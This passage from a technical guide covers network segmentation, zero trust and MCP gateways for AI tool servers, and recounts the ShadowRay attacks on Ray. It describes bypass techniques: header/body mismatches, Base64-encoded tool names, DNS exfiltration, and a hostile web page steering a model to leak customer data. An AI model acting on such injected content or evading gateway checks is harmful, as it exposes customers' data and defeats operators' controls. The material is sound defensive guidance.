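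The orders server can further limit an intruder on client machine 1 by requiring a token as well as a certificate. The certificate identifies the program, while the token identifies the employee and specifies what that employee has allowed. The intruder then has to wait until somebody logs in or find a token that is still valid, though that may not take long on a machine in daily use.

All 39 neighbours can still open a connection to port 8000 and begin a handshake. The server has to process their messages, including any certificates, before it can refuse them. If the server's TLS code has a flaw in how it handles those messages, an attacker could exploit it from the meeting-room screen, even though the screen isn't on the list of allowed clients.

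## Restricting which machines can connect to tool servers

A firewall can drop the meeting-room screen's first packet, so the screen never reaches the orders server's TLS code or its tools. The firewall has far less information about the caller than a server that checks tokens or certificates, and it can't replace those checks. But an administrator can usually add a firewall without changing the client or the server, which helps when the company didn't write the tool server's code.

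*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), distinguishes two scales of segmentation. Macrosegmentation separates large areas, such as development and production systems. Microsegmentation separates small groups of resources, so that a server can communicate only with the machines it needs to.

### What each filter can identify

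| Filter | Where it acts | How a rule can describe the caller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Operating system of the tool server's machine | IP address | An intruder with administrator rights there can switch it off |
| VLANs with a firewall between them | Switches and routers | VLAN or IP address | Doesn't filter traffic within a VLAN |
| Cloud security group | The provider's network, outside the virtual machine | IP address or another security group | Works only in that provider's cloud |
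| Kubernetes network policy | Network software on the cluster's machines | Labels on containers, or IP address | Has no effect if the network software doesn't support it |

A source address is weak evidence of which machine sent traffic on a shared segment. The screen can use client machine 1's address, much as it impersonated the orders server earlier. A VLAN (virtual local area network) makes this harder by splitting one physical network into several that behave as if they were separate. The switch typically assigns the screen to a VLAN by the socket it is plugged into, so using a false IP address doesn't move it to another VLAN. Traffic between VLANs has to pass through a router or firewall, where the company can set rules.

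A cloud provider enforces security group rules outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who controls the tool server can't remove them without access to the cloud account. A rule can also admit every machine in another group, such as `ai-clients`, so it doesn't need updating when machines join or leave that group.

Publishing a container's port can accidentally bypass the host firewall. On Ubuntu, Docker redirects traffic for a published port before it reaches the rules managed by `ufw`, the usual firewall tool. A port that `ufw` lists as blocked may therefore be open to the whole network segment.

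CISA notes that filters in network equipment have limited information about programs and users, while software on each device has more but may not run on appliances or older systems. That incompatibility is a small problem for this company, because protecting the tool servers requires firewalls on four machines and none on the printer or the meeting-room screen.

### Twelve pairs on the segment

Suppose the company allows only its 3 client machines to connect to its 4 tool servers. It puts the client machines in one VLAN, the 33 ordinary machines in another and each tool server in a VLAN of its own. The firewall between them admits connections from the client VLAN to the servers' tool ports and blocks all other connections to the servers. That leaves 3 × 4 = 12 of the 156 pairs. If the four servers shared a VLAN, they could connect to each other, which would add 4 × 3 = 12 pairs.

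Under the same assumptions as before, including that the tool servers require no credentials, an intruder can now use these back ends:

| Machine the intruder controls | Number of machines | Back ends within reach before | Back ends within reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs neither a client nor a tool server | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Runs an AI client | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Runs a tool server | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total over all 40 machines | 40 | 160 | 16 |

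The average falls from 4 back ends to 16 / 40 = 0.4. But nothing changes on the three client machines, where employees read e-mail and open web pages. If every break-in started on those machines, the new VLANs would not reduce the number of back ends an intruder reaches.

Separate rules for the six wanted pairs would lower the total from 16 to 10. The client machines would then need fixed addresses, and someone would have to edit the rules whenever an employee got a new laptop. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls simple firewalls "a very poor choice" for microsegmentation because they are costly to administer and slow to adapt. The warning is fair for a large network, but six rules are manageable.

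CISA recommends moving one application at a time, in four phases: choose what to protect, identify its dependencies, select a policy, then test and deploy it. The test can use a permissive mode, in which the filter typically records traffic it would have blocked but lets it through. The company might then discover that its overnight program for late orders runs on a machine outside the client VLAN.

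CISA says that microsegmentation "can significantly enhance" security but gives no figure. Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (September 2026) also says that it will reduce lateral movement (an intruder moving from one system to the next). The reduction from 160 to 16 is a calculation about who can connect and doesn't predict how many break-ins the company will suffer.

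### A default-deny policy, line by line

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines. It groups them into pods, and each pod normally has its own network address. Suppose the company moves the orders server and one AI client into Kubernetes. This policy admits that client to the server and blocks other pods:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
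  name: orders-from-ai-client
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: { app: orders-server }
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
    - from:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels: { kubernetes.io/metadata.name: assistants }
          podSelector:
            matchLabels: { app: ai-client }
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 8000
```

| Lines | Effect |
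|---|---|
| `apiVersion`, `kind` | Tell Kubernetes that this is a network policy and which format it uses |
| `metadata`, `name` | Give the policy a name for administrators |
| `namespace: tools` | Limits the policy to pods in `tools`, one of the named areas of the cluster |
| `spec` | Begins the rules |
| First `podSelector` and its `matchLabels` | Select the pods to protect, those with the label `app: orders-server` |
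| `policyTypes: [Ingress]` | Applies the policy to incoming connections only |
| `ingress`, `from` | Begin the list of permitted callers |
| `namespaceSelector` and its `matchLabels` | Require the caller to be in the namespace `assistants` |
| Second `podSelector` and its `matchLabels` | Also require the caller to have the label `app: ai-client` |
| `ports`, `protocol`, `port` | Permit connections to TCP port 8000 only |

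Once a policy selects a pod for incoming traffic, Kubernetes blocks every incoming connection that no policy permits, so the policy needs no explicit "deny" rule. Policies only add permissions, so a second, looser policy for the same pod would allow connections that the first one blocked. The machine running the pod can always connect to it.

If the administrator writes `- podSelector` instead of `podSelector` for the caller, the namespace and label conditions become alternatives. Every pod in `assistants` can then connect, and so can any pod in `tools` with the label `app: ai-client`.

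Anyone allowed to create pods in `assistants` can give one the label `app: ai-client`, so the label doesn't work as a credential. The administrator should limit who can create pods there, and should test the policy by calling port 8000 from a pod without the label.

### Several programs behind one address

A firewall on the orders server can't distinguish between the programs on client machine 1, because they all send from the same address. A rule that admits requests from the AI client therefore also admits requests from the untrusted game and from a hostile web page in the browser.

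A firewall on client machine 1 has more information about each connection. Linux can filter outgoing connections by user account, and Windows by program file. The company could run the AI client under its own account and let only that account connect to the tool servers. This would stop the game from connecting, but an intruder with administrator rights on the machine can remove the rule.

Rose and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which approved applications run in separate virtual machines or containers and the network blocks requests from everything else on the device. The company has to maintain and secure each virtual machine or container.

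### Where a tool server may connect

Outbound rules limit the connections a tool server can open to other machines, but administrators often leave those connections unrestricted. For example, a new security group in Amazon's cloud blocks all incoming traffic but allows all outgoing traffic.

The orders server only needs to reach the orders database, the authorization server whose public keys it uses to check tokens, and the parcel company's tracking system. The company blocks its connections to anything else and sends traffic for the parcel company through a filtering proxy, a server that forwards web requests only to approved destinations. The proxy can identify the parcel company's system by hostname, whereas a firewall rule would need its IP address, which can change.

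Suppose an intruder can make the orders server send requests, through request forgery or by running commands on it:

| Destination of the request | Result |
|---|---|
| The printer's control page | The firewall blocks it |
| The cloud metadata service, 169.254.169.254 | A host firewall can block it |
| `attacker.example`, with stolen orders | The proxy refuses to forward it |
| The orders database | The request passes |
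| The parcel company's tracking system | The request passes |

The metadata service needs its own rule because Amazon's security groups don't filter traffic to it. Hostname lookups can also leak data, since an intruder can put stolen text into a name such as `c2VjcmV0.attacker.example` and read it from the DNS query. The company can prevent this by letting only the proxy look up outside names.

Outbound rules can't stop theft through a permitted destination. In the GitLab case described earlier, the tool server uploaded its own access token to GitLab, which it had to reach for its normal work. The rules also don't affect data that a tool returns to its caller, because the reply travels back over the connection the caller opened.

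In its MCP guidance, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, with a list of specific web addresses and access methods. For encrypted traffic, an ordinary proxy can check only the hostname. To apply rules to the path or method, it has to decrypt the request, so an intruder who gets into the proxy can read secrets there. The NSA also advises denying a server access to internal networks it doesn't need.

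The same guidance recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls, and grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. A weather tool can share a zone with other tools for public data, while tools for sensitive records belong in a separate one. This separation helps with a tool that fetches web pages, because its proxy can't limit it to a short list of sites. An intruder gains little by misusing the tool if its zone contains no internal systems or stored credentials.

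Network zones don't separate data inside the AI client, however. If one client uses both the web tool and the orders server, a hostile page can cause the model to fetch a web address containing a customer's details. The firewalls don't block this because both connections are permitted. The NSA notes more generally that servers with no connection to each other can receive information through a shared client.

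### A gateway in front of the tool servers

A gateway is a server between AI clients and tool servers that checks and forwards calls. Unlike a firewall rule for port 8000, it can allow client machine 1 to look up orders and stop it from cancelling them:

1. The client sends its call to the gateway, with an access token or a client certificate.
2. The gateway verifies the credential and identifies the client and, if there is a token, the employee.
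3. It looks up which tools this client may call on the orders server.
4. It records the call and refuses it if the tool isn't on the list.
5. It sends a permitted call to the orders server over a separate connection, with a credential of its own.
6. It returns the result to the client.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made step 3 easier, because a gateway can now read the method and tool name from the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, load balancers previously had to decrypt a request and parse its whole JSON body to find the name. A gateway still has to decrypt the connection, because TLS encrypts the headers too.

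A developer can also have the client copy a chosen argument into a header, which the Agentic AI Foundation calls the underrated part of the change. A gateway could use that header to send a database query to the right region, for example. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, warns that a developer who picks the wrong argument puts passwords or personal data where every proxy and log along the way can record them. Akamai sells protection for MCP traffic, but the warning follows directly from how the feature works.

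Their other concern is a request whose headers and body disagree. Suppose client machine 1 may call only `query_orders`, and an intruder on it sends this, shortened to the relevant lines:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.internal
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: query_orders

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
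    "arguments": { "order_id": "5512" }
  }
}
```

A gateway that reads only the headers lets the request through. A server that follows the current version of the protocol would compare the tool names in the header and body and reject the call, but the older version used in this request doesn't require that check, so a server that still supports it may cancel the order. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that gateways with header-based rules reject requests that use versions without the check. This also blocks older clients, so a gateway that has to serve them should take the tool's name from the body.

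MCP lets a client write a tool's name in Base64, which represents data in plain characters, so `cancel_order` can arrive as `=?base64?Y2FuY2VsX29yZGVy?=`. A gateway that blocks the literal text `cancel_order` would miss the encoded version, so gateways must decode such values before inspecting them. A list of permitted tools is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any name it fails to recognise.

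For the record in step 4, the NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:05:12Z",
  "client": "spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/1",
  "user": "employee-17",
  "server": "orders",
  "tool": "query_orders",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "5512" },
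  "decision": "allowed",
  "result_sha256": "9c1f..."
}
```

The exact parameters can include customer data, so the log itself needs protection.

### Bypassing or taking over the gateway

If the meeting-room screen can still connect directly to port 8000 on the orders server, the gateway's rules and log don't apply to its calls. The company should set the firewall on each tool server to accept tool traffic only from the gateway. The network then needs three connections from clients to the gateway and four from the gateway to servers. The gateway's list limits tool traffic to the six wanted pairs.

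The company can test the firewall by trying to connect to the orders server directly from an ordinary machine. The connection should fail. The company can also compare the orders server's logs with the gateway's. A call that appears only in the orders server's logs bypassed the gateway.

The gateway holds a credential for each of the four servers because MCP forbids it from passing on a token that the client obtained for the gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway can therefore use all four back ends, while an intruder on the tickets server's machine can directly use only one. Gateway software can also contain flaws. In mcp-router, described earlier, one unprotected port exposed every server behind it. The NSA warned in May 2026 that security proxies that support MCP were still maturing, and advised caution when using them with sensitive data.

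If the gateway fails, all tool traffic stops. Rose and colleagues point out that attackers can find and overload such a shared entrance, so it needs spare capacity. The company can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by giving the gateway's credentials only the rights its clients need and by keeping the releases server behind a separate gateway. It should also send log entries to a machine where the gateway can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend keeping agents in isolated areas without write access to logs.

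### The case for a trusted internal network

Some administrators see no need for credentials inside a well-protected network. They argue that outsiders can't misuse a tool server they can't reach, and that one firewall is easier to run than tokens or certificates on every server. This argument is strongest for old software that has no login.

The central rule in NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) is "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the company must meet the same security requirements as one from outside, and systems should always act as if an attacker were already on the network. Permission to use one resource doesn't automatically extend to another.

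Rose and colleagues compare the problem to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted to that level. The company's original segment is like a boarding area with 40 machines in it, including the forgotten test machine. They propose making such areas as small as possible and moving the checks closer to each resource.

A zero-trust network can still use firewalls. SP 800-207 lists microsegmentation among its three main approaches and predicts that most organisations will combine zero trust with a protected perimeter. Adopting zero trust can be a large project. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges the US defence department's programme of 152 activities into five phases. A company with four tool servers could reasonably start by requiring a credential on each.

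### ShadowRay

A series of attacks on Ray offers a practical test of both positions. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs, often for machine learning, across a cluster of machines. It isn't an MCP server, but it had the same weakness. It ran code from anyone who could reach its interface for submitting jobs, without requiring a credential. Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported the missing authentication and advised users to run Ray on isolated networks.

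Anyscale, which maintains Ray, had by then fixed four of the five flaws researchers had reported, but not this one. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls the reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, Anyscale considered the lack of authentication a design decision, because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. The company planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

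Attackers had already found open clusters about two months before Anyscale's post. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo reported that intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many of the machines stored a history of typed commands, which may have contained secrets from production systems. Oligo counted hundreds of companies with Ray open to the internet, and The Record reported thousands of compromised servers.

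Anyscale replied that the affected clusters were misconfigured, and published a tool for checking them. It added that the clusters it hosts for customers were not affected, because they have authentication enabled. That weakens its case for leaving authentication out of the open-source version, since Anyscale itself did not rely on restricting network access alone.

Attacks continued despite the warning and the checking tool. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers turned Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, quotes Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. The number of servers actually broken into may be much smaller.

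NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw as disputed and repeats Anyscale's position that Ray is meant only for a "strictly controlled network environment". Operators have been able to require a token since version 2.52.0, but in that version they had to turn the check on with `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, according to the original text of NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The CVE programme withdrew that entry because it overlapped with the older one and did not describe a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model. It did not dispute that the check was off by default.

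A strictly controlled network would have kept these attackers out, as Anyscale says. But many operators still did not have one two years after the first warning, and their clusters had no other defense. Requiring a token by default would have protected most of the exposed clusters even without such a network. The ShadowRay attacks therefore support NIST's case against relying on the network alone.

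The reported attacks came through ports open to the internet, so they are weaker evidence about intruders who start inside the network. An intruder on client machine 1 is already in the part of the network that the firewall admits and may also be able to use the AI client's token or certificate.
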